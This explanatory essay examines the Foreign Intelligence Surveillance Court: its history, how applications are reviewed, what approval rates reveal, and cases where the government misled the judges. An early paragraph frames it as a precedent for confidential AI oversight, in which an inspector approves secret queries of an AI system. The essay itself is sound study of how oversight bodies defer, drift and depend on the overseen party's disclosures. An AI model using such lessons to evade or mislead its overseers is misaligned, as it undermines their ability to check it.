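# The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court as a precedent for secret approval of queries

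## The court, its powers and what a query is

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is a federal court in Washington, D.C., that decides in secret whether the United States government may carry out national-security surveillance. Congress created it in 1978. Its judges usually hear only from government lawyers (*ex parte* proceedings). The target of an order does not attend and is not told that the order exists, as the privacy group EPIC explains in *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)*. The target receives notice only if the government later uses the results against them in court.

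Intelligence agencies keep both their data and their questions secret, since a suspect who learns that an agency is asking about his phone will stop using it. Somebody still has to decide which questions an agency may ask. In the United States a small group of judges, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, has made some of those decisions for nearly fifty years. In confidential AI oversight, an inspector checks an AI system through questions whose inputs and answers stay largely secret. Its designers also have to settle who approves the questions, and whether the approver will still check them properly after the first few hundred.

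### Why Congress created the court

In the mid-1970s a Senate committee under Frank Church investigated the intelligence agencies. Its report detailed allegations that the executive branch had abused its authority to conduct domestic electronic surveillance, according to *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court and Court of Review, 1978-present*, a history by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. The Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA)* (2024) also traces the law to revelations of widespread privacy violations in the Watergate era. *The Evolution and Jurisprudence of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court* (Donohue, 2021) describes years of hearings on programmes that had gathered large amounts of information about American citizens with little or no oversight. Donohue is a law professor at Georgetown and one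 of the outside experts the court can call on for advice.

The Supreme Court had meanwhile put pressure on Congress. In a 1972 ruling, usually called the Keith case, it considered whether the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, allowed the government to wiretap for security reasons without a judge's approval. Donohue reads the ruling as barring domestic security surveillance without independent judicial oversight. The Federal Judicial Center reads it more cautiously, as suggesting that national-security investigations might require a warrant. The ruling dealt with domestic threats and left open the question of surveillance of foreign powers, which Congress then addressed.

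The *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978* let the Attorney General authorise some surveillance without a judge for up to a year, such as tapping lines that only foreign governments use, provided there was no substantial likelihood of picking up an American's communications. The court mostly handled the remaining cases, in which Americans' communications might be picked up.

At first the court could approve only electronic surveillance. Congress added physical searches in 1994, and business records and devices that log the numbers a phone dials or receives in 1998.

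### Who sits on it

The court originally had seven judges, and Congress raised the number to eleven in 2001. The Chief Justice of the United States chooses them from the federal district courts, which are trial courts, and must draw them from at least seven of the country's judicial circuits. A president nominated each of them and the Senate confirmed them as district judges, but their part-time appointment to this court requires no further confirmation. The Chief Justice announces the appointments publicly, so outsiders know who the judges are even when they know nothing about the cases.

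A judge serves for at most seven years and cannot serve again. The terms are staggered, and one to three judges leave in a typical year, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's description. The judges take week-long turns as duty judge in Washington, and at least three of the eleven must live near the city so that someone can handle emergencies.

Congress also set up a Court of Review to hear the government's appeals when the surveillance court refuses an application. The Chief Justice also picks the three judges of this court, which did not need to meet until 2002.

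### The test for a traditional order

A traditional order allows surveillance of one target. The government applies in writing, under oath and with the Attorney General's approval. The judge must then find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that a foreign power or its agent is using or is about to use each "facility" in the application, such as a phone line or an email account. Probable cause means a reasonable basis in fact, which falls well short of proof. Under the U.S. Code section *Issuance of order*, the judge makes both findings "on the basis of the facts submitted by the applicant".

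Judges in ordinary criminal wiretap cases ask whether there is probable cause to believe that someone is committing a crime. Judges on the surveillance court mainly ask who the target is and for whom he works. Their decisions therefore depend heavily on how the law defines a "foreign power" and its "agent", and Congress made the definitions stricter for Americans. In 1978, "foreign power" covered governments, foreign political factions and international terrorist groups. A foreigner could count as an agent simply by working in the United States as an officer or employee of a foreign power. A "United States person", roughly a citizen, a permanent resident or an American organisation, counted only for knowingly engaging in sabotage, terrorism, or spying that involved or might involve a crime, or for knowingly helping with any of these. A judge may not treat an American as an agent solely because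 of activities that the First Amendment protects, such as political speech.

The agency must also have minimisation procedures, rules that limit what it keeps and shares about Americans, and its application must contain all the statements that the law requires. An order against an American lasts up to ninety days, after which the government must apply again. Orders against foreign powers and against foreign agents who are not Americans can last a year. Before 2024, the first order against such an agent could last at most 120 days. In an emergency, the Attorney General can start surveillance before applying to the court, but must apply within seven days.

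### One phone number, three kinds of approval

The test above fits a wiretap on one suspect. The surveillance court has also approved whole collection programmes and sometimes ruled on queries, which are searches of data the government already holds. An invented example shows how much these decisions differ. An American woman living in Washington has the phone number 202-555-0143.

Suppose the FBI believes a woman is passing secrets to a foreign intelligence service. Its application names her as the target and her phone number as the facility. A judge reads the FBI's facts about the woman and the phone, and signs an order if they support the required findings about each. The FBI starts recording her calls only after the judge has approved both the target and the number.

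In May 2006 the surveillance court approved a government request to collect telephone metadata in bulk, an order listed in the Federation of American Scientists' index of the court's documents. Metadata here means records of which number called which and when, without the conversation itself. Under an order of this kind, a phone company hands over all its customers' records, including those of people nobody suspects. The judge rules on the collection as a whole and does not see those people's numbers.

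Section 702, a 2008 provision for collecting foreigners' communications, is another way the government can collect her calls. Suppose the National Security Agency (NSA) targets her cousin in Lisbon, a Portuguese citizen, for foreign intelligence. The agency then collects his calls, including those with her. Each year the court reviews a certification, which is a package of categories and rules. By its own account it "does not rule on each proposed target", so no judge has considered the cousin or the woman in Washington.

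A query is a search of communications that have already been collected. For example, an analyst might type the phone number 202-555-0143 into the database months after they were collected. The number is the selector, the identifier that the analyst searches for. The NSA's *U.S. Person Query Terms Explained* compares this to finding an email in an inbox. A query collects nothing new from companies and starts no new recording, but it lets the analyst see stored communications involving the person who uses that number, including those from before anyone had a reason to be interested in that person.

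Who approves a search depends on the rules in force. In March 2009 the surveillance court issued an order requiring its approval, case by case, for queries of the phone records. Under Section 702 the court has mostly approved general rules for searching and left individual searches to the agencies.

When a judge has approved the surveillance of one suspect, the stored data are mostly that suspect's communications, and searching them later adds little. But when a programme has gathered the communications of thousands of people, no one singles out an individual, such as the woman in Washington, until someone runs a query. In 1978 Congress required a judgement about the individual before surveillance began, whereas in a programme that judgement comes only at the search, if at all.

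The *FISA Amendments Reauthorization Act of 2017* (U.S. Congress, 2018), which renewed Section 702 in January 2018, required written querying procedures that comply with the Fourth Amendment, made the surveillance court review them, and had the agencies keep a record of every search term that identified an American. It defined a query as "the use of one or more terms to retrieve" communications of or concerning Americans from the Section 702 data. An FBI agent working on a criminal investigation with no link to national security could search for an American without a court order but needed one to read the messages the search returned, unless the search was designed to find foreign intelligence or lives were at risk.

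The definition of a query is open to dispute. An amendment submitted in April to the House Rules Committee (2026) proposed defining a query as "any technique, whether manual or automated, to detect or retrieve" information from the Section 702 data. That wording would cover software that scans stored messages for a pattern without anyone entering a name or number, though it is arguable whether the 2018 wording does.

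### The laws that changed the court's work

The court moved from single targets to programmes because of what happened after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Bush administration ran a surveillance programme called STELLARWIND entirely outside the 1978 law, and from 2004 the Justice Department tried to bring parts of it under the court. Donohue writes that this took creative legal interpretation, because Congress had designed the statute around particular targets. The main laws are these:

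- **1978:** The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act created the surveillance court and the Court of Review.
- **2001:** The USA PATRIOT Act let the government use the court when foreign intelligence was "a significant purpose" of the surveillance, no longer "the purpose", and widened access to business records.
- **2008:** The FISA Amendments Act added Section 702, under which the court reviews rules and categories in place of individual targets.
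- **2015:** The USA FREEDOM Act prohibited bulk collection under the business-records and dialling-data provisions, required publication of significant rulings where possible, and set up a panel of outside experts, called amici, to advise the court.
- **2018:** The renewal of Section 702 required querying procedures and put them under the court's review.
- **2024:** The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act renewed Section 702 again and tightened the government's duty to vouch for the accuracy of its applications.

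*Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Litigation* (Reagan, 2023), a history for the Federal Judicial Center, describes the same shift in the court's supervision from surveillance incidents to surveillance programmes, and adds that it also became more litigated and more public. Donohue is more critical, arguing that Congress in 1978 did not envision the court supervising programmes.

### Deference and drift

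Critics of the court often call it a rubber stamp. That charge mixes two claims, that the court defers and that it has drifted. Deference means accepting the applicant's account of the facts or the law without testing it independently, and drift means becoming more deferential over time. A body could defer from its first day without ever drifting, or begin as demanding and drift for years before anyone outside noticed.

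Congress required some of the court's deference. In every application, a senior official certifies that the information sought is foreign intelligence and cannot reasonably be obtained by normal investigative techniques. If the target is an American, the judge may reject the certification only if it is "clearly erroneous", and if the target is a foreigner, the judge checks only that it was included. A judge who accepts a doubtful claim about normal techniques may therefore simply be applying the statute.

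The surveillance court approves most of the applications it receives, but that alone doesn't prove the charge that it is a rubber stamp. Suppose two judges each approve 98 of every 100 applications. One questions the government's lawyers about every weak point and makes them come back with better facts before she signs, while the other signs without asking anything. A strict judge may even have the higher rate, because lawyers stop bringing her applications they know she will refuse.

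The court's refusals can also be misleading. In 1980 the Justice Department began asking the surveillance court to approve physical searches, which the 1978 law did not mention, and the court issued the orders. That October its presiding judge, George Hart, passed on a memorandum in which the court's legal adviser concluded that it had no authority to issue them. In June 1981, under a new administration, the department filed another such application with a brief arguing that the court lacked jurisdiction over it. Judge Hart turned the application down, and every other judge on the court concurred. A tally of grants and refusals would count this as a refusal, although the government got the ruling it wanted and remained free to claim authority to search without the court. The ruling is also weak evidence that the court deferred to the government, since its own adviser had reached the same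 conclusion months before.

Drift in the court's standards is even harder to detect from the approval rate. The rate could stay at 98 per cent for twenty years while applications got weaker and judges asked fewer questions, and it could rise only because the government had learned the standard. Judges serve at most seven years, so a change lasting decades would have to pass through the court's precedents, its staff lawyers, or the government lawyers who appear before it week after week.

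Better evidence would be how often the judges demand more facts about an application, whether they catch errors themselves or learn of them from someone else, and what they do about those errors. Outsiders had almost none of this evidence for the court's first two decades. Donohue counts more than 14,000 orders between 1978 and 2001 but only one public opinion, Judge Hart's 1981 refusal.

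## How an application is decided and what the approval rate shows

### From read copy to signed order

The surveillance court seldom formally refuses an application, because the government usually learns what the judge thinks before it files the official version. In July 2013, a month after newspapers revealed the bulk collection of phone records, the court's presiding judge, Reggie Walton, explained this routine to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Walton (2013) wrote that most applications follow a seven-day cycle.

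Suppose the FBI applies to record the calls of the woman in Washington on 202-555-0143. At least seven days before they want a ruling, lawyers in the Justice Department's Office of Intelligence send the court a near-final draft, known as a read copy. It contains the facts about the woman and the order the lawyers want the judge to sign, but not yet the signatures of the senior officials who must approve the application. In an emergency, the lawyers can skip the seven-day wait.

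One of the court's staff lawyers checks the draft against the statute. Perhaps the FBI has explained why it suspects the woman but not how it knows that she uses this phone and her husband doesn't. The staff lawyer calls the Justice Department on a secure line to ask, and such calls happen every day. The staff lawyer then writes an analysis for the duty judge that points out the weak spots and sometimes recommends that the judge ask for more facts, shorten the order, or require the FBI to report regularly on how it carries out the surveillance.

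The duty judge reads the draft and the analysis and forms a preliminary view. She may be ready to sign without a hearing, or she may want to impose conditions, get more information or hold a hearing. The staff lawyer tells the government's lawyers her view. They can then add facts, accept a narrower order, ask for a hearing to argue against the conditions, file the application unchanged, or drop it. At a hearing, the participants include at least the Justice Department lawyer who prepared the application and a witness from the agency.

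The government then files the final, signed application and the judge rules on it. She can still rewrite the order herself. If she intends to refuse, the court prepares a statement of reasons, and the government can appeal. If the lawyers drop the application after a phone call, no statement is required and there is nothing to appeal. The court keeps the staff lawyer's analysis and the judge's notes so that the next judge can see the earlier doubts if the government asks to renew an order.

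New or complicated requests take longer. The court's staff lawyers may meet the government's lawyers about them, from once or twice a month to two or three times a week. The court was in the Justice Department's headquarters until 2009 and now works from a secure space in the federal courthouse.

### Eleven refusals in 33,900 requests

The critics' best-known figure is the number of requests the court has denied. Between 1979 and 2012, federal agencies submitted 33,900 requests and the judges denied eleven, an approval rate of 99.97 per cent. Clarke's law review essay *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?* defends the court on this point and collects examples of the criticism. The legal scholar Theodore Ruger wrote in 2007 that the government had no such success in any other American court. Donohue told the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2013 that the success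 rate raised a serious question about whether the court was doing what Congress had set it up to do. The *Washington Post* reported the same year that some critics called the court a rubber stamp because it had almost never turned down a warrant.

Sources differ on the exact number of refusals. The blog post *Charting 33 Years' of FISA Reports to Congress* (2013), on Outside the Beltway, used the Attorney General's annual reports to count one refusal before 2000 and twelve among 21,914 applications from 2000 to 2012. It also found that the court first modified an application in 2000 and had modified 498, or about 2 per cent, by the end of 2012. The post says it is hard not to see something of a rubber stamp in these figures.

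Walton answered that these reports count only final applications, so they omit drafts that government lawyers changed or dropped after a call from the court. In October 2013 he sent the committee a first estimate of these omissions (Walton, 2013). From July to September, the court's questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4 per cent of matters, either to the government's information or to the powers that the court granted. Corrections of typing errors did not count. Walton believed the three months were typical, but he warned that deciding whether a change was substantial, and whether the court alone had caused it, could be "a judgment call" because most of the exchanges are informal.

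If the judge shortens the order on the woman's phone from ninety days to sixty, or the FBI adds a paragraph to show that the phone is hers, the application can count among the 24.4 per cent even though the FBI still records her calls. Joel Brenner, a former inspector general of the NSA, therefore overstated what the figure shows when he wrote in *The Data on FISA Warrants* (2013) that the court "bounces a quarter" of the government's applications. There was also no earlier figure to compare, because Walton's staff had only just begun counting, in a summer when the press was attacking the court.

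Still, the figure shows that judges do not simply sign whatever they receive. James Boasberg, who served on the court from 2014 to 2021 and presided over it for part of that time, similarly estimated at a privacy conference in March 2026 that the court requires changes to about 20 per cent of applications before approving them, according to the legal news service MLex (2026). In one of his examples, a judge asks how the government knows that the target, rather than his wife, will be using a computer.

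Such a question can stop surveillance of the wrong person, and the government's lawyers can also learn from it what to write next time. The count of changes includes both effects without separating them.

### Why the applicant almost always wins

Clarke offers a different explanation for the 99.97 per cent, which does not depend on how strict the judges are. Preparing an application takes time and money, and a lawyer who regularly appears before the same few judges does not want to embarrass herself with a bad one. If she can also predict how they will rule, she will file only the applications that will succeed. In an ordinary lawsuit, two sides who both foresee the result can settle, but a government agency that wants a secret wiretap has nobody to settle with, so it still files the requests it expects to win.

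The argument depends on the lawyers being good at predicting how the judges will rule, and Clarke gives two reasons to think they are. The lawyers have filed tens of thousands of requests, and the judges tell them their preliminary view before the final filing, which removes much of the doubt even in close cases.

An approval rate can hide how strict a court is. Suppose the government could make 1,000 requests in a year, with merit scores spread evenly from 0, where the facts support nothing, to 1, where they prove the case. If a strict court approves only requests that score above 0.7, lawyers who know this file only the 300 that qualify. If a lenient court sets its bar at 0.3, they file 700. Both courts approve every request they receive, but the lenient one allows surveillance in 400 more cases, all on weaker evidence.

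The same model also reveals a problem with Walton's percentage of changed applications, which looks like a better measure. If the lawyers misjudge the strict court's bar and put it at 0.6, they send in 400 drafts, and 100 of them fall short. After the phone calls, they withdraw those 100 and file the other 300.

| The court's bar | Where the lawyers think it is | Drafts sent in | Drafts the court stops | Final applications approved |
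|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 300 | 0 | 300 of 300 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 700 | 0 | 700 of 700 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 400 | 100 (25%) | 300 of 300 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 900 | 200 (22%) | 700 of 700 |

The lenient court in the last row stops 22 per cent of drafts, and the strict court in the first row stops none. The share of drafts a court stops depends on how badly the lawyers have misjudged it, as well as on how strict it is. In this simple model, the number of requests indicates the court's strictness, because a stricter court receives fewer. In practice, that number also depends on how many spies there are and on what other means of collection the agencies have.

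If Clarke is right, critics cannot use the approval rate, their favourite statistic, as evidence against the court. His argument does not support the court's defenders either, and he does not claim that it does. He calls the worries about secret opinions and one-sided hearings reasonable, and argues that the debate should be about what the court approves rather than how often, because so little can be learned from the rate.

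### Are other judges any stricter?

If Clarke is right, we should expect other judges who hear only the government to approve nearly everything too. The closest comparison is the criminal wiretap, which police and prosecutors obtain under Title III of a 1968 crime law. Between 1968 and 2012, state and federal agencies made 50,419 requests for these wiretaps, and judges approved 99.93 per cent of them. Federal judges can also let investigators search a home and tell the owner later. In the year to September 2008, they approved 760 of 763 requests for these delayed-notice warrants.

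Clarke uses these figures to argue against James Carr, a former judge of the surveillance court, who attributed its approvals to the low standard of probable cause that Congress set for it. Criminal wiretaps require evidence of a crime, yet judges approve them at almost exactly the same rate, so the lower standard can't explain why the surveillance court's rate is so high.

Outside law enforcement, approval rates are high but not as close to 100 per cent. Judges in Connecticut approved 90 per cent of one-sided requests for domestic abuse restraining orders from 2009 to 2013, and the patent office accepted 92 per cent of one-sided requests to re-examine a patent. These are looser comparisons because, as Clarke concedes, the other side can get a hearing later.

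The surveillance court's supporters have even argued that it is tougher than the courts that rule on criminal wiretaps. Walton noted in a footnote to his July letter that judges refused only five of 13,593 criminal wiretap applications from 2008 to 2012. *Confirmed* (2017), from the national-security blog emptywheel, made a better comparison using the first full year of reports on both systems. In 2016 the surveillance court denied 8 of 1,485 applications to watch or search people inside the United States, about 0.5 per cent. State and federal judges denied 2 of 3,170 wiretap applications, about 0.06 per cent.

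The gap is probably smaller than it looks. The surveillance court's eight denials include any applications that the government abandoned after learning that the judge would deny them. The two wiretap denials include only those that courts reported, so a weak request that a prosecutor quietly drops may never be counted. The blog also added a correction after a magistrate judge, one of the junior federal judges who handle most other warrants, complained that magistrates do not issue wiretaps. He said nobody kept statistics on how often magistrates granted, denied or changed the requests they did receive.

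All these comparisons show only that the surveillance court resembles other courts, which may also be rubber stamps. Clarke finds this objection credible but replies that critics would then have to challenge every one-sided hearing, including those for criminal warrants.

*Unwarranted Warrants?*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review article by Miguel de Figueiredo, Brett Hashimoto and Dane Thorley, provides some evidence about how carefully judges read ordinary warrants. It covers tens of thousands of requests in Utah, where police apply through an electronic system that records when a judge opens a request and when the judge decides it. The judges approved about 98 per cent of the requests. The median review took about three minutes, and roughly one in ten took a minute or less.

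Three minutes may be enough for a simple search on a standard form, but it leaves little time to question a police officer's account. A comparison with ordinary warrants is therefore a poor way to show that the surveillance court is careful. The surveillance court does better on procedure alone, since a staff lawyer studies each application for days and writes an analysis before the judge decides. The Utah study could measure how long judges spent because the system logged it, but the surveillance court has published no comparable record of its judges' time.

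Ordinary criminal cases also offer a second chance to catch a mistaken wiretap approval. Prosecutors usually use what they hear on the wiretap at trial, where the defendant can ask the judge to exclude it. Most targets of the surveillance court's orders never learn of them, so a mistaken approval there is less likely to come to light, even when the judge was more careful.

### Who chooses the judges

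The Chief Justice alone chooses the court's members, and some critics think this explains its approvals. They worry that one person can fill a secret court with judges inclined to trust the executive. When Clarke wrote, most of the sitting judges had first joined the federal bench as appointees of Republican presidents, as had been true throughout the court's history.

Clarke replies that judges from across the federal bench, who are politically far more mixed, approve criminal wiretaps and delayed-notice warrants at the same rate. If Republican deference produced the surveillance court's rate, rates in the other systems should vary with the judges' politics, but he reports that they don't.

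This answers a narrow version of the worry. Clarke's reasoning implies that equal approval rates cannot show that two judges are equally strict, whatever their politics. A fair test would compare how judges with different backgrounds ruled on similar applications, but the published counts do not identify the judge.

The choice of judges probably matters more in the few cases that raise a new legal question. A judge deciding whether the FBI has enough evidence about one woman can rely on a statute and thousands of earlier orders. He has much more freedom when deciding whether a law on business records covers every customer of a phone company, and other judges may follow his reading for years. Carr told Congress in 2013 that such questions came up only "once in a very great while". These cases barely affect the approval rate, since a request for the phone records of millions of people counts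 the same as a request to tap one phone.

### The counts since 2015

Congress ordered better statistics in 2015. The USA FREEDOM Act requires the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts to publish what happened to applications each year, according to the office's *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*. The office counts abandoned drafts as denials, while the Justice Department still publishes its own count of final applications.

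The approval rate depends on how applications are counted. For 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) reported 254 final applications for electronic surveillance or physical searches. The court approved surveillance in all 250 applications that included a request for it, and modified the orders in eight. The report also gives the courts' count, which starts from 257 proposed applications. The court granted 157 of these as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three entirely. The first count gives an approval rate of 100 per cent, while the second shows that the judges accepted only 61 per cent of requests as the government wrote them.

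The *Report of the Director of the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts* (Duff, 2020) counts an order as modified if the court has, for example, added a reporting duty, changed the description of the target or the phone, tightened the rules on handling Americans' data, or shortened the surveillance. It counts an application as denied in part if the court approved some targets, phones or methods and rejected others. The later report (Mauskopf, 2022) uses the same rules and notes that a case counts as granted rather than modified when the court's questions lead the government to add facts to its application but the order itself stays the same. Walton's 24.4 per cent included such cases, so the newer counts are narrower.

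The table covers applications for electronic surveillance, physical searches, or both, in eight of the eleven years from 2015 to 2025. It leaves out business records, dialling data, surveillance of Americans abroad, and the yearly Section 702 certifications. The last column of figures gives the share of decided applications that the court modified or denied, wholly or in part.

| Year | Applications | Granted as proposed | Modified | Denied in part | Denied in full | Changed or denied | Source |
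|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 (from 8 June) | 857 | 697 | 155 | counted as modified | 5 | 19% | Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts |
| 2016 | 1,485 | 1,141 | 310 | 26 | 8 | 23% | Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts |
| 2019 | 863 | 586 | 224 | 37 | 16 | 32% | Duff |
| 2021 | 391 | 271 | 97 | 20 | 3 | 31% | Mauskopf |
| 2022 | 324 | 221 | 80 | 16 | 7 | 32% | Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts |
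| 2023 | 329 | 243 | 71 | 13 | 1 | 26% | Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts |
| 2024 | 308 | 228 | 64 | 15 | 0 | 26% | Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts |
| 2025 | 257 | 157 | 82 | 15 | 3 | 39% | U.S. Department of Justice |

At the end of each year in 2023 and 2024, one application was still awaiting a decision. For 2017, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts reported 1,614 applications of all kinds, of which the court modified 391, denied 50 in part and denied 26 in full. The court thus modified or denied, in whole or in part, 29 per cent of all applications, compared with 21 per cent in 2016. In its post *U.S. Courts Release 2017 FISA Report* (2018), EPIC took these figures as a sign that scrutiny had increased substantially.

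Some news outlets reported that the court rejected a record number of applications in 2017. *Contrary to Reports, We Cannot Say FISC Rejected a Record Number* (2018), a post on the blog emptywheel, pointed out that the courts had used the new way of counting for only two and a half years, so nobody could compare 2017 with the court's earlier decades. By the Justice Department's older method, the court approved every final application in 2017 that the government did not withdraw.

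The available counts, which have no equivalent before 2013, are some evidence that the court has not become more deferential since then. If it had, the share of applications that its judges changed or denied should have fallen. That share rose from 23 per cent in 2016 to about 32 per cent in 2019, stayed there until 2022, dropped to 26 per cent for two years, and reached its highest level in the table in 2025. Although this measure is narrower than the one Walton used for the summer of 2013, it had passed his figure by 2017. Full denials stayed rare throughout, and there were none in 2024.

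The table does not show why the court changed a larger share of applications in 2025. The judges may have become stricter, but the applications changed as well. The government filed 1,485 in 2016 and 257 in 2025, a fall of 83 per cent. If it mostly stopped filing applications that were easy to approve, the court would change a larger share of the rest even if the judges were no stricter. Weaker drafting by government lawyers would have the same effect.

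The fall in numbers has no single accepted explanation. The Hill's *Intel community surveillance declined in 2020* gives the number of people targeted as 1,833 in 2018 and 451 in 2020. Intelligence officials told reporters that the pandemic had probably changed how their targets behaved (Fortune, 2021). But the decline began in 2019, before the pandemic, and applications were still falling in 2025. The FBI was also criticized in 2019 for its applications to wiretap a former Trump campaign adviser. Lawyers who expect harder questions file fewer requests, as in the worked example, and this may explain part of the decline. The government can also get some of the same communications through Section 702, without an individual order.

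## A judge who hears the facts from one side

A judge must rule on the facts in the application, which the FBI chooses, so she can change or refuse it only for weaknesses she can see there. The court's staff lawyers can spot a gap in an agent's account, such as a failure to explain whose phone is involved, but they are much less likely to notice a missing fact if the account makes sense without it.

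Suppose the FBI's application about the woman in Washington describes three meetings between her and a foreign intelligence officer. All three took place, the dates are correct, and the judge signs the order. But the FBI also has a memo showing that she reported each meeting to the CIA, whose staff thought she was being honest. A judge who knew about the memo might well refuse to sign. But nothing in the application would lead the judge to ask for it, and the woman, who would certainly have mentioned her reports to the CIA, doesn't know the application exists.

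A criminal trial might reveal the memo, but most targets are never tried, and those who are would probably not see the application. If the Attorney General swears that disclosure would harm national security, the trial judge reads the application without the defence, as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2002) noted in an opinion that all seven of its judges joined. In the *Statement of Michael E. Horowitz* (2019), the Justice Department's inspector general told a Senate committee that no opposing party had ever challenged the court's orders afterwards.

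The court therefore depends heavily on the government to report its own mistakes. The court's Rule 13(a) requires government lawyers to correct a misstatement once they discover it, so how quickly a judge learns of an error depends on how hard the government looks for it.

### Errors in more than 75 applications

In the 1990s the judges worried that the FBI would use their orders, which are in some respects easier to get than criminal wiretaps, to gather evidence for prosecutions. So they approved arrangements known as walls. Someone outside the criminal investigation, usually the chief lawyer of an FBI field office, read the raw intercepts and passed on only what might be relevant evidence. In the biggest cases, such as the bombings of two American embassies in Africa, prosecutors needed permission from the court itself.

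The wall between intelligence and criminal investigations could protect people only if the FBI described it truthfully to the court. In March 2000 the government began telling the court that FBI criminal investigators and federal prosecutors in New York had received intercepts without permission in four or five cases. In September it admitted errors in some 75 applications related to major terrorist attacks. The FBI director had wrongly certified that a target was not under criminal investigation. Agents had sworn statements that hid the sharing of intercepts with prosecutors and left out the FBI's earlier relationship with a target.

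More errors emerged in March 2001. In another series of applications, the FBI had described a wall between separate intelligence and criminal squads, but all the agents belonged to the same squad, and the supervisor of both investigations did all the screening.

The judges had called a special meeting in November 2000, at which the Justice Department explained what had gone wrong "but not why". They decided to reject inaccurate sworn statements, whether or not the agent had meant to mislead them, and barred one FBI agent from swearing to applications. They left the investigation to the internal disciplinary offices of the FBI and the Justice Department, which by May 2002 had been investigating for more than a year without publishing a report. The judges still did not know how the false information had got into the applications or why it had gone uncorrected for over a year.

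The judges did act on what they knew. When the Justice Department proposed new rules in 2002 that would let prosecutors advise on whom to put under surveillance, the court cited this history and struck out that part. This was the court's strongest response, but the Court of Review overturned it six months later, in November, as Reagan recounts.

Outsiders learned the details only in August 2002, nearly two years after the government's confession, when the court's presiding judge sent the opinion to a Senate committee. The Los Angeles Times (2002) reported that word of the FBI's disputes with the court had leaked earlier.

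### The 2011 opinion on internet collection

The errors of 2000 concerned particular investigations. In 2011 the court learned that it had misunderstood how a whole programme worked.

Under Section 702 the NSA gets some messages from internet companies and intercepts others as they travel across the network, which it calls upstream collection. The court had approved upstream collection believing that the NSA picked out individual messages to, from or mentioning a target's address. On 2 May 2011, less than two weeks after filing that year's certifications, the government told the court, in a letter with "Clarification" in its title, that the NSA was taking whole internet "transactions", bundles of data that can contain many separate messages. If the address of the cousin in Lisbon appears in one message out of twenty in a bundle, the NSA also gets the other nineteen, even if they have nothing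 to do with him.

The NSA had been collecting transactions since before the court first approved a Section 702 certification in 2008. Judge John Bates questioned the government about this for five months in 2011. He and his staff sent written questions, and he met senior Justice Department officials in July and held a hearing in September. The NSA also had to supply figures, so its staff read through a statistically representative sample of six months' upstream collection. The collection continued during this time, as the statute allows while a review is pending.

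On 3 October, Bates ruled in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* that the NSA's rules for handling bundles of several messages violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, and he refused to approve that part of the programme. Upstream collection supplied only about 9 per cent of the internet communications that the NSA acquired under Section 702. According to Lawfare, a national-security law site, Bates approved most of what the government wanted.

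In a footnote, Bates called it the third time in under three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about a major programme. The earlier cases involved the phone-record programme, where the NSA had routinely broken the search rules, and a programme that collected internet metadata in bulk. Almost every record the metadata programme had produced since the first order in 2004 included data that the court had not authorised. The government had repeatedly assured the judges otherwise, and the NSA noticed the problem only after reviewing the whole programme in August 2009.

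Bates also noted that unauthorised electronic surveillance can be a crime, but he left that question for a separate order. The main consequence in the published rulings was a change in the rules, which Bates approved on 30 November, eight weeks after his refusal. Upstream collection went on, but the NSA now had to keep some transactions apart from the rest and delete upstream data by default after two years instead of five. It also could not use a message to or from an American in a transaction unless the message involved the target or someone's life was in immediate danger.

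Bates asked searching questions, but only after the government had disclosed the facts he asked about. In earlier years his court had approved the same procedures based on sworn statements in which the heads of the agencies described a different kind of collection.

### The four Carter Page orders

In the summer of 2016 the FBI was investigating whether anyone in Donald Trump's presidential campaign was coordinating with Russia. In mid-August its agents proposed surveillance of Carter Page, who had advised the campaign on foreign policy. FBI lawyers considered probable cause a "close call", and the FBI did not yet apply to the court. In September the agents received reports about Page from Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer, which officials said pushed the request "over the line". A Justice Department lawyer warned that someone connected to a rival campaign might have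 hired Steele, but the FBI's leaders still supported using his reports. The court issued the first surveillance order on 21 October 2016 and renewed it three times.

Horowitz and his staff later read more than a million documents and conducted over 170 interviews. They found seven significant inaccuracies and omissions in the first application and a total of 17 by the last renewal.

All four applications left out Page's relationship with another American agency, an omission that closely resembles the invented memo about the woman in Washington. The agency had approved him as an "operational contact" from 2008 to 2013. He had told it about his dealings with certain Russian intelligence officers, and one of the contacts he described overlapped with facts that the FBI cited in its application. An employee of the agency had judged him candid.

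In January 2017, the FBI interviewed the main source behind Steele's reports, and the interview raised significant questions about their reliability. The agents did not tell the Justice Department's lawyers, who kept relying on the reports. Horowitz told the Senate that all three renewals omitted this information, but his office, the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, soon corrected its *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019) to refer only to the second and third.

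The number of such errors grew over the renewals, even though the FBI knew more each time and could have caught them, because agents added new information that helped the case and did not reconsider the old. A judge who read her predecessor's notes could find doubts about the facts in the earlier application, but the notes could not cover facts that nobody had disclosed.

The worst single act was by an FBI lawyer, who altered an email from the other agency to say that Page was not a source, according to a summary of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *In re Accuracy Concerns Regarding FBI Matters Submitted to the FISC* (2019). Horowitz's office discovered the change, and the government reported the lawyer's conduct to the court in October and November 2019, three years after the first order. On 5 December the court demanded information about other matters the lawyer had been involved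 in.

Horowitz found no documentary or testimonial evidence that the agents who helped prepare the applications had deliberately misled anyone, but he said that none of their explanations excused the errors. He declined to speculate about whether accurate applications would have failed. The Justice Department, however, concluded that at least the last two applications had lacked probable cause, according to an order the court released in January 2020.

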